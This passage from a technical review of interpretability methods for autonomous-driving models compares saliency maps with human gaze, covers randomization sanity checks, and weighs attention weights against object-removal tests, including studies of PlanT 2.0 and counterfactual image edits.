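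Karim and colleagues accept that gaze is a reasonable but imperfect reference. People look at one spot at a time and can miss something important in a fast-changing scene, whereas the model can process many road users at once. Karim and colleagues conclude that the scores on crash clips underestimate the quality of the maps. This may be true, but an imperfect reference can also make a map score too high, for example if both the map and the viewers are biased towards the middle of the road. In the companion study, only 65% of viewers' attention was on objects involved in the crash, even after they had noticed one. And if the model is better than people at finding the relevant regions, as the researchers also claim, a faithful map should differ from gaze.

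There is still a decent case for the benchmark. People have to interpret these maps, and a map is easier to use when it highlights the objects they would have picked out themselves. A mismatch can also be an easy way to spot a possible problem. For example, if an anticipator's map keeps highlighting the corner of the frame where YouTube channels put their logos, the model is worth investigating.

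A mismatch doesn't show that the model is wrong, though. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains models that answer questions about pictures, describes cases where the model answered correctly even though its map differed from human attention. In one, the model relied on the surface and lines of a sports court while people looked at the players, and either was adequate evidence for the answer.

Researchers still make the same inference as Karim and colleagues. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps that start out scattered and narrow to important objects, and says this represents how humans make decisions. Outside driving, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treat eye-tracking data as the ground truth for saliency maps of bird photographs, chest X-rays and faces. They emphasise that their models were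 never trained on gaze, which makes the eye-tracking data an independent reference.

Comparing a saliency map with human gaze is more interesting when the model wasn't trained on gaze, because any resemblance must have arisen some other way. But the score depends on both the model and the method that produces the map. Stefani and colleagues use different methods for different types of network, so when one type matches gaze better, the reason could be the network or the method.

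### Measuring gaze match and faithfulness together

Liu and colleagues measured both how well saliency maps matched human gaze and how faithful they were to the model, using two models that detect objects in road scenes. They recorded the gaze of 49 people searching for vehicles in one set of 160 images and of 27 people in another. To measure faithfulness, they deleted pixels in the order of their ranking in the map and recorded how far the detector's confidence fell. They also added the pixels to a black image and recorded how far confidence rose.

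Across images, how closely a map matched human gaze was weakly related at best to how faithful it was. In the insertion test, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.09 for the two detectors, so gaze match accounted for about 3% of the variation in faithfulness at most. In the deletion test, the correlations were slightly negative but not significant.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues also treated the human gaze map itself as an explanation of the detector. It usually did better on the insertion test than the Grad-CAM-style maps, although the viewers did not know how the detectors worked. But for models that classify photographs, the human maps did worse than Grad-CAM.

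The task probably explains the difference. A vehicle detector has to use the pixels of vehicles, and people searching for vehicles look at them, so their gaze is bound to land on much of what the detector must use. A photograph classifier is less constrained, as is a crash anticipator, which can get the right answer from traffic density, weather or a logo. The good result for detectors therefore may not carry over to anticipators.

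Liu and colleagues also tuned eight settings of a saliency method to make its maps resemble gaze. For one detector, YOLO-v5s, this raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.084 and the deletion score from 0.448 to 0.566, where higher is better for both. Most of the gain came from blurring, which alone raised the scores to 0.081 and 0.561. They fitted the amount of blur to gaze, but because the original maps were very patchy, a sensible amount chosen without eye-tracking data might have done nearly as well.

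Training the model itself to produce human-looking maps is riskier. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this on small artificial pictures of clothes against photographic backgrounds. They added false clues, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the right answer in up to 95% of the training pictures. Then they trained networks with an extra penalty whenever the saliency map highlighted anything outside the garment.

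The share of the map that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the false clue no longer went with the right answer, accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher than without the penalty. Masking out everything except the garment in the training pictures worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points, because it removed the false clue. It did little for clues that masking can't remove, such as a colour cast over the whole picture. A difference in video quality between YouTube and BDD100K would be another such clue.

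Their experiment also contains a real example of the watermark problem. Some networks relied on the coloured square, so maps that highlighted it could be highly faithful, even though any human judge would have given them low scores. Combining all the training methods made the networks rely more on the garment and moved the maps onto it, but measured faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the networks' reliance had.

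The pictures were tiny and the target was the outline of the garment, not gaze, so the numbers won't transfer to road video. Karim and colleagues chose the mapping method that best matched gaze but didn't train their model to match it. Choosing a method this way also favors maps that resemble gaze, but less strongly than training does.

A deletion and insertion test would have been a better basis for that choice. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) describes a similar choice between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ for a model that classifies hand signs. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers and looked more precise. The Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and beyond, but they did better in deletion and insertion tests on 200 images, so the researchers used Grad-CAM. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend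 on how many pixels the tester removes at a time and what replaces them.

### Randomizing the weights

Another test is easy to run and needs neither gaze data nor deleted pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change drastically. If it doesn't, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

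Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as they should when the model's layers were randomized. Two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. A third group gave mixed results. For example, integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

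Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no trained model. This is a particular problem for gaze benchmarks because people look at cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which have plenty of edges. A map that only traces outlines could therefore get a respectable gaze score on road video, and that score would be much the same whether the model anticipated well or had random weights.

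Later work has mostly kept the test while narrowing what it can prove:

- *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered some of the weaker methods so that they became much more sensitive to random weights.
- *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomization, but that the result depends on how the tester draws the random weights.
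- *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the outcome also depends on the data, so the test can't decide between methods alone.
- *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test in 2018, which supports Karim and colleagues' choice of it better than its gaze score does. Passing is necessary, but it only shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. Grad-CAM did poorly on Liu and colleagues' road-scene detectors, where its maps highlighted many areas that had little to do with the detected vehicles, because averaging the gradients discards their position. The same weakness applies to Karim and colleagues' network, and they report neither a randomization test nor a deletion test on it.

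### Do human-looking maps earn trust?

Much of the interest in these maps is about trust. Karim and colleagues write that interpretable maps help users establish "faith and trust" in the model, and they cite an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in autonomous driving. Their own study didn't measure trust. The volunteers watched videos but weren't asked what they thought of the maps.

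The wider evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite studies of image models in which human-like explanations seemed to increase trust. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments only on tasks where attention weights are faithful to the model. Even on these tasks, explanations based on attention weights did not increase people's trust, while other kinds of explanation did.

More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. Karim and colleagues also hope that the maps will reduce some drivers' blind trust in unreliable models, but this requires a map to look wrong when the model is wrong. Choosing a mapping method because its maps resemble human gaze works against this, since it favours methods whose maps look right. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) studies how errors in a self-driving car's explanations affect passengers' comfort and reliance. If a map highlights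 a pedestrian when the model is actually responding to video compression, passengers have no way of noticing the error.

A useful trust experiment would therefore include a bad model. Researchers could train one crash-anticipation model on crash and safe clips from the same source, and another on clips where a watermark reveals which ones show a crash. They could then show people the maps from both models and ask which model they would want in their car.

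## Do a driving model's attention weights identify the objects that change its decision?

Attention weights, unlike gaze maps and saliency maps, are part of the calculation that produces a model's output, so it seems reasonable to expect the decision to depend on the object with the largest weight. Researchers can test this by removing that object and checking whether the decision changes.

### Masking the hot spots of a steering network

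Kim and Canny ran a test of this kind in 2017, using patches of the image instead of objects. Their steering network describes each of its 200 image cells with 64 numbers. For every cell i, a small trained layer combines those numbers with a memory of earlier frames and outputs a score sᵢ. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Three cells with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network uses the weighted cells to predict how sharply the human driver turned. Nobody labels the important cells. Training adjusts the weights mainly to make this prediction more accurate.

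To find out which highlighted regions affect the steering, Kim and Canny go through four steps:

1. They enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the image and blur it into a heat map.
2. They sample 500 random points from the map, with more points where the weights are high, and pool points from consecutive frames.
3. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones.
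4. They black out the pixels inside one cluster at a time, run the network again and measure how much less accurate its steering becomes. Clusters with an effect stay on the map, and the rest disappear.

On two driving datasets, most clusters of high attention had no effect on the model's steering. The share was 62% on about seven hours of highway and city driving and 58% on about an hour of highway driving.

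The exact percentages are less certain because Kim and Canny don't state how large a change counted as an effect. Masking one cluster at a time can also miss regions that can substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane markings. Measuring accuracy instead of the change in output is also a problem. If blacking out a shadow improved the steering, the shadow had been making it worse, and an explanation should include it.

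The maps also depend on the strength of a training penalty that spreads the attention weights over more of the image. Kim and Canny tried three strengths. Stronger penalties gave visibly wider maps, but the average steering error on the first dataset hardly changed (2.52°, 2.56° and 2.44°). Networks that steer about equally well can therefore produce different heat maps of the same road.

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, tried to make the attention weights more selective in ChauffeurNet, a planner that receives a top-down drawing of the road and traffic. Adding ordinary attention made the planner less accurate and produced maps that highlighted much of the scene. They then forced the planner to compress the weighted features into one short list of numbers, which left room only for the most useful information. The new maps were sparse, often with weight on just a few vehicles,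 and accuracy improved slightly.

The road layout was hard to compress, so the planner receives it through a separate branch that bypasses the attention weights. Anything in that branch can change the planned path without appearing on the attention map. A sparse attention map is easier to read, but a vehicle it highlights may still have little effect on the plan.

### The dispute over language models

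Language researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that they largely do not. Jain and Wallace studied models that classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative. The attention weights on individual words often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. When Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights, or searched for very different ones, the prediction often stayed nearly the same. If most of the weight can move from "brilliant" to "and" without changing the prediction, a heat map that highlights "brilliant" is weak evidence of how the model made it.

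Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, breaks that connection and doesn't show that any real model would use the alternative weights. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first.

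To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The alternative weights did much worse than the original weights on three of the four datasets and equally well on the fourth. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words matter.

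Another of their checks is easy to apply to driving. They forced a model to give every word the same weight and measured how much accuracy it lost. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights were hardly necessary and could not explain much. Kim and Canny's steering network may have the same problem, because a version without attention steered about as accurately on two of their three datasets. On the third, attention reduced the average error from 1.57° to about 1.2°.

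*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) came closest to an object removal test. It set the largest attention weight in a text classifier to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had a larger effect than removing the random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision. This is partly because texts contain repetition. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

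Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items, most important first, until the decision changed. For 10 of 16 models, more than half of the texts needed fewer removals when the items were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by attention. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains a model's decision depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

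*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, cites work arguing that attention's usefulness as an explanation depends heavily on the task. It therefore needs to be tested in driving models specifically.

### How PlanT 2.0 turns objects into a plan

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran such a test on PlanT 2.0, a transformer planner for the CARLA driving simulator. The planner receives a list of nearby objects instead of video. Each entry gives an object's type, position, size, heading and speed, and further entries describe the road layout, speed limit and route (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025, *PlanT 2.0*).

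The planner has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights. A head scores how well each entry matches the entry that is collecting information, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The planner therefore has 64 attention weights for every pair of entries, so no single weight represents its attention to a pedestrian.

The planner outputs eight waypoints, spaced a quarter of a second apart, and 20 path points, spaced a metre apart. The third and fourth waypoints determine the planned speed, and the path points determine the steering. The planner learned from about 500,000 scenes to imitate a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's exact data.

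Because the planner's input is a list of objects, researchers can delete or move an object without editing pixels. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this and found that the planner relies on several shortcuts. At simulated roadworks, for example, it steers around the obstacle because of the traffic cones. When they deleted the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, the planner no longer reacted. A faithful map of this decision would have to highlight the cones and not the sign, although a person would probably look at both.

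Another shortcut relies on the car's angle rather than on any object. When the car waits behind an obstacle with traffic coming the other way, turning it by 10 to 15 degrees makes the planner suddenly choose normal driving speed. The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go. An object removal test could show that the oncoming cars have no effect, but neither that test nor a map of attention on objects would identify the angle as the cause.

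### Scoring an object's relevance

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns. In each scene, they removed one object at a time, ran the planner again and calculated the object's relevance:

R = max(Δv / 2.0, Δp / 1.5)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and Δp is the average distance in metres between matching points on the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1.

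If removing a pedestrian changes the planned speed by 5 m/s and the path by 0.3 m, the speed term is 5 / 2.0 = 2.5 and the path term is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. The relevance is the larger term, 2.5, and the pedestrian counts as relevant. Only the larger term matters, so an object can qualify through steering alone. If the planner changes lanes to pass a slow van without slowing down, removing the van might change the speed by only 0.4 m/s but the path by 2.4 m, for a relevance of 1.6.

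The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output varies with the order of the objects in the list, although the order has no meaning. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez reordered the objects many times and set each floor at the 99th percentile of the resulting changes. If removing an object changes the output by less than the floor, the change could be due to the new order of the list.

### Combining 64 weights into one score

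They compared three ways of combining the weights:

- **Last layer:** average the eight heads of the final layer and ignore the other layers.
- **Sum:** add up the weights from all heads and layers.
- **Rollout:** average the heads in each layer, then multiply the layers together to follow information through the network.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced rollout. A transformer layer adds new information to what an entry already contains, so rollout has to account for what the entry keeps. In the version in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), each layer's averaged weights A become 0.5A + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the information each entry keeps.

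A two-layer planner shows why this can matter. In the first layer, the entry for a van takes all its new information from a pedestrian beside it, and the output entry takes none from the van or the pedestrian. In the second layer, the output entry takes all its new information from the van. The last-layer and sum methods both give the van a score of 1 and the pedestrian 0. Rollout gives each 0.25, because half of what the van's entry passes on came from the pedestrian.

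Rollout still uses only the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that its terms "information flow" and "influence" describe the rollout calculation, not the exact changes inside the transformer. So a rollout score, like a raw attention weight, doesn't measure an object's effect on the plan.

Each method gives an object a separate score for every output entry, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up the scores for the 20 path points and the two waypoints that set the speed. This may rank objects that affect only speed too low. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.4 for each speed waypoint and 0.05 for each path point, for a total of 1.8. A car that scores 0.1 for all 22 entries gets 2.2 and ranks higher, although the pedestrian's score for each speed waypoint is four times the car's. Relevance treats speed and path separately, so ranking the objects separately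 for each would have matched it more closely.

The last step is to decide which scores are high enough to flag an object. The rule ranks the objects by score and divides each score by the next one down. It finds the first ratio above a threshold β, then flags the higher-scoring object in that pair and every object ranked above it. With scores of 10, 8, 3 and 2.9, the ratios are 1.25, 2.67 and 1.03. A threshold of 1.1 flags only the first object, a threshold of 2 flags the first two, and a threshold of 3 flags none. A low threshold therefore flags something in almost every scene, but often only one object.

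### What the weights found and missed

None of the three methods identified the relevant objects reliably. The last layer did worst at every threshold, both in recall (the share of relevant objects that it flagged) and in precision (the share of flagged objects that were relevant). Of the other two, the sum method had higher recall and rollout had higher precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that rollout favours objects with high weights in many layers, whereas a few high weights anywhere in the network can produce a high sum.

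The table gives the sum method's best recall, at a threshold of 1.1, and its best precision, at a threshold of 2.0, so no single threshold achieves both.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object flagged | Precision, two objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | none in the data | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
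| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

On a straight single-lane road, the relevant object is nearly always the car ahead, and the planner's weights tend to be highest there. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think this may come from the expert, which sets its speed according to the distance and relative speed of the object in front. But the weights are often high even when removing the car ahead would not change the planner's decision, such as when that car is already travelling at the speed the planner would choose on an empty road. This helps explain why about three in four flagged objects on straight roads were irrelevant.

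The same tendency probably explains the more serious error at the simulated junction, where the sum method flags the departing car ahead and misses the object crossing the planner's path. When a junction has one relevant object, the method misses it in about 15% of cases, including some where a correct explanation would matter most.

The recall of about 48% with two relevant objects may be partly due to the threshold rule and not the attention weights. A threshold of 1.1 often flags only one object, and flagging one of two relevant objects gives a recall of 50%. Recall would therefore be close to 48% if the top-ranked object were almost always relevant and the rule usually flagged nothing else. In one example, two slow cars block both lanes and the method flags only the one in the planner's own lane. The published results don't show how often the second relevant object came second in the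 ranking, so it is unclear how many of the misses are due to the threshold.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how far relevant objects stood out from the rest, using only scenes where all three methods had found every relevant object. At the 95th percentile, the ratio between a relevant object's score and the average irrelevant object's score was about ten times as large for relevance as for attention. Some of this gap is inevitable, because the definition of relevance keeps irrelevant objects close to zero. Still, an attention map can rank the right car first while making many other objects look important.

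### Why earlier studies of PlanT were more favourable

Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) introduced the original planner in *PlanT* and reported that its attention weights reliably identified the most relevant vehicle. They ranked vehicles with the sum method and tested the ranking with a rule-based expert that could react only to the top-ranked vehicle at each moment. If the expert still drove well, the weights had picked out a vehicle worth reacting to.

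The expert kept 96.8% of its normal driving score when it was given only the vehicle PlanT chose, but 29.1% when it was given only the nearest vehicle. Renz and colleagues also ranked vehicles for a different planner, PlanCNN, by removing each one and measuring the change in its planned path. With that ranking, the expert kept 82.8%. Because the two rankings come from different planners, PlanT's higher score doesn't show that attention explains a planner better than removal does. PlanCNN may have depended on the wrong vehicles, in which case a correct explanation of it would get a low score.

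The errors that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted also don't necessarily lower the expert's driving score. When no vehicle is in the way, any vehicle can be selected by attention weight without affecting the score, because the expert checks it for a possible collision, finds none and drives on. When two slow cars block the road, one is enough to make the expert brake. The 96.8% is therefore compatible with low precision and with missing the second of two relevant objects. It fits the high recall in scenes with one relevant object quite well, although the two results come from different versions of the planner.

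Even by this standard, PlanT made some clear mistakes. In one scene, it gave the highest weight to a vehicle close behind it and missed the one that mattered. In other scenes it did very well, such as when it ranked a distant vehicle above two nearer ones that were driving away at high speed.

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, compared PlanT's attention weights with human judgement. They showed people overhead views of 409 short simulated drives and asked which vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car. At least five people judged each drive, and an object counted as important if at least three of them marked it. The table gives average precision, where higher is better.

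| How objects were ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All objects equally important | 0.159 |
| Removal only | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention weights | 0.572 |
| Distance from the car | 0.630 |
| Gupta and colleagues' full method | 0.710 |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count this study as evidence in favour of attention, but PlanT's weights did worse than ranking objects by distance, and removal did worse still. The removal scores came from another planner, LAV, so again the difference is not due to the method alone. But removal probably did worse mainly because people also marked vehicles that could become dangerous. A car in the next lane may not affect the current plan but still be worth watching in case it swerves. Gupta and colleagues' full method allows for this by also checking whether a collision would follow if a vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes.

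One of their failure cases shows how far this standard is from measuring relevance to the model. When they removed a black truck, LAV planned to slow down, which makes no sense on the road. They count the truck's high removal score as an error, but the score is correct as an explanation of LAV, because removing the truck did change the plan, and an engineer would want to know about it.

Which method does best thus depends heavily on the standard. In Li, Chan and Chen's test, removal did better than attention weights at finding what had made a human driver stop. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) instead judge the maps of a camera-based driving model by their overlap with reference regions and their correlation with the model's control signals. A correlation between highlighting and braking is encouraging, but it could also arise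 because both increase in heavy traffic.

### Limits of the PlanT 2.0 test

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's noise floors are coarse. A speed change of 2.0 m/s is about 7 km/h, and 1.5 m is almost half the width of many lanes. If a pedestrian makes the planner stop when it would otherwise creep forward at 1.8 m/s, the pedestrian counts as irrelevant unless the path also changes a lot. Some of the objects counted as false positives for attention may therefore have had real but smaller effects, so its true precision could be higher than the table suggests. The floors seem to keep out most of the noise. If objects with no real effect often passed them by chance, some of the straight single-lane scenes would have contained two relevant objects, and none did.

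Removing objects one at a time can also make two objects look irrelevant when either alone would make the planner stop. The test then doesn't count high attention to them as correct. The two slow cars that block both lanes don't cause this problem, because removing either one opens a way through.

The test also doesn't compare the attention weights with a simple baseline, such as a rule that always flags the nearest object ahead. On straight roads, that rule might have done about as well as the weights. Comparing the two would show whether the weights contain any information about the plan beyond the position of the car in front.

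All the scenes are simulated, and the results apply to one planner trained on one expert. A different expert might well lead to different attention weights. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect most of the shortcuts they found to carry over to camera-based models in CARLA, because the shortcuts come from the training data. They are less sure about driving outside the simulator.

Finally, PlanT 2.0 receives exact object boxes, while a video model has to find pedestrians in the pixels. A video model's attention weights usually belong to image patches, and a single patch may contain part of a pedestrian, part of a parked car and some road. A pedestrian's box can be deleted without changing the rest of PlanT 2.0's input, but removing a pedestrian from video requires filling in the road behind them, and the model may react to the filled-in pixels.

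## How can an object's influence on a driving model be tested directly?

Researchers can test directly whether a pedestrian made a model brake by removing the pedestrian from the input and running the model again. This is simple when the input is a drawing of the road or a list of objects. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) mentions an early test in which researchers deleted objects from ChauffeurNet's drawing of the road and checked whether the prediction changed. With camera images, the result can depend on how the object is removed.

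Researchers use five main kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What it changes | What it holds fixed | What else it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking pixels | A patch becomes black, grey or "missing" | The other pixels, the car's speed and route | The patch looks like nothing on a real road |
| Filling in the background | Invented road replaces the object | The same | Leftover shadows and glare, errors in the fill |
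| Deleting an object in simulation | The object's entry in the scene | Everything else, exactly | Other traffic, once the simulation runs on |
| Generating an altered image | For example, a green light turns red | Speed and route, usually the road layout | Anything the generator redraws by accident |
| Changing internal features | Numbers inside the network | The camera images and the trained weights | Every output that uses those features |

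### Images that no camera would take

A driving model's training data probably never included a black rectangle covering a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. If the planned speed changes after masking, the cause could be the pedestrian's removal or the rectangle itself. The rectangle can also hide a real effect, because a model that responds to it as it would to a dark van will keep braking, and the pedestrian will look irrelevant.

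Li and colleagues compared two kinds of mask in a simpler version of their "Go" or "Stop" model and found that the choice of mask affects which object is identified as the cause. Blacking out an object's pixels found the annotated cause more often for parked vehicles (32.4% against 28.8%) and congestion (82.6% against 77.3%). Marking the pixels as missing worked better for crossing vehicles (38.5% against 36.2%) and crossing pedestrians (19.3% against 13.5%). They suspect that a black patch is good enough when the cause is large and close to the car.

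### Filling in the road

Image generators can now replace a pedestrian with plausible road. The result looks much more natural, but an object also leaves traces outside its outline. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a removed vehicle whose taillights leave a red glare in the image. They had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which also edits shadows, reflections and glare beyond the object's outline, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the other two. The researchers then discarded every scene in which something still revealed the removed object.

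Human ratings can't show whether an edited image is normal for the model, because a network may respond to faint patterns that people don't notice. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real frames to test six driving models, and used two better checks on their edits. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original frame and in 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road, so that any change in the plan had to come from the patch. These changes were 5% to 17% as large as the effect of removing a pedestrian.

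The same study shows that a change in the plan is not always a sensible response. Among 121 cases in which the plan moved noticeably, it ended up farther from the pedestrian in 43 and closer in 42. Yang, Huang and colleagues also identified 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. Only 15 of these (1.9%) showed real avoidance, meaning that with the pedestrian in view the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

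To get that many cases, they set the models' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s, although the car was standing still in most of the recordings. This speed can contradict the video for a model that processes several frames. As a control, they also darkened the image to resemble night, which moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did. Lighting can matter, since a careful driver might slow down at night, but three of the six models planned to drive faster in the darkened images.

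In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased every detected object from 210 street scenes, one at a time. They ran the 3,062 edited images through Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and measured how far its average planned path moved. A car had the largest effect in 78 scenes, a person in 48, a traffic light in 41 and a tennis racket in one.

But the rankings were very unstable. Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, and Panda and colleagues ran the test with three random seeds. Only about 6% of objects kept their rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object. Sampling noise could also explain the instability, and without a measure of that noise, the tennis racket result may well be due to chance. Running the unedited image with different seeds would measure it by showing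 how far the path moves when nothing has changed, much as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured PlanT 2.0's noise by reordering its list of objects.

Two features of the set-up could also affect the rankings. Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model's input was already unusual before they removed any objects. The top-ranked objects were also large, averaging 38,706 pixels compared with 13,932 for those ranked second. Large vehicles plausibly matter more to a planner, but removing them also leaves a larger area to fill with invented road.

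Image edits usually leave the record of the car's own motion unchanged. If the car has been braking for a pedestrian for a second, its speed history still includes that braking after the pedestrian is edited out. A model that relies on this history will keep braking, so the test will show no effect from the pedestrian. That result is correct for this frame, but it doesn't explain why the braking began.

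### When each of several pedestrians is enough

Removing objects one at a time can also miss joint causes, such as several pedestrians who are each enough to stop the car.

In a scene with a group of pedestrians, Li and colleagues' method gave every pedestrian a high risk score because removing any one of them moved the model towards "Go". They found this odd, since the car should still have stopped for the others. Their network fills in the missing pixels from neighbouring ones, and its deeper layers combine information from wider areas. They therefore suspected that removing one pedestrian also weakened the network's information about the people alongside.

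To check, they painted out each pedestrian in turn and ran the same model without the special treatment of missing pixels, and the scores fell. The two ways of removing the same person gave different results, so at least one was not measuring the effect of that person alone.

A single scene is not enough to prove Li and colleagues' suspicion, though they take the lower scores as proof. The lower scores are appealing partly because they match what a sensible driver would do. But a badly trained model might respond to the number of pedestrians, in which case removing one should change its output.

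Removing objects together solves this problem. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that produces a different decision when changed. By this definition, the whole group explains the stop. But testing every set is difficult, because Panda and colleagues' scenes contain about 15 objects on average, and 15 objects form 105 pairs, 455 groups of three and 32,767 sets in all. A set can also include different kinds of objects. Panda and colleagues mention a scene in which a person on the crossing and two red lights were each a reason to stop.

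### Simulated and generated scenes

Simulation avoids the problem of what to put in the gap left by a removed object, as in the PlanT 2.0 study. Researchers can also run the model's new plan in the simulator to check whether the car would hit something. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes a simulated run with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. With working cameras, the model began to slow down. Without visual input, it stayed close to the path from the original recording, which had no obstacle. This is a single illustrative run, and because all visual input was cut off, it shows that the model needed its cameras but not which pixels it used.

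The longer a simulation runs after an object is deleted, the less it isolates that object's direct influence on the planner, because other road users can also behave differently. For example, if the deleted pedestrian had been holding up a van, the van now moves off, and the planner may respond to the van.

Image generators can also add or change objects. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited the front-camera image given to a small planner while keeping its route and speed history fixed. In one example, turning green lights red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. A language model wrote the editing instructions from a list of detected objects to keep the edits plausible, for instance by adding pedestrians only where there was a crossing.

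Adding an object is harder than removing one. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited roadside scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals but only 76.7% of insertions. A new vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground. If the car is badly placed, a planner might brake for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real car.

Other generators search for a change that flips the decision, instead of starting from an edit chosen by a researcher. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), STEEX changes the style of a scene but keeps its layout, while OCTET can also move objects. STEEX could therefore show that a planner depends on the colour of a light, but it isn't suited to testing whether the planner would go if a pedestrian stood a metre further back.

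*SAFE* (2023) uses a saliency map to guide its search for image edits that change the model's decision. In one scene, it faded out the vehicle in front and the decision changed from "Stop" to "Go". This is good evidence that the vehicle mattered, provided that the faded image is realistic enough. The paper goes further and concludes that the model has learned to focus on relevant features. But because the saliency map steered the edits towards the vehicle, the search could easily have missed some other change, such as a brighter road surface, that would also have changed the decision.

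### Regions that are sufficient and necessary

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, search for the image regions that influence a planned path without first defining what counts as an object. They tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which each receive images from six cameras. Their method divides the six images into small regions, then searches for a set of regions that passes two tests.

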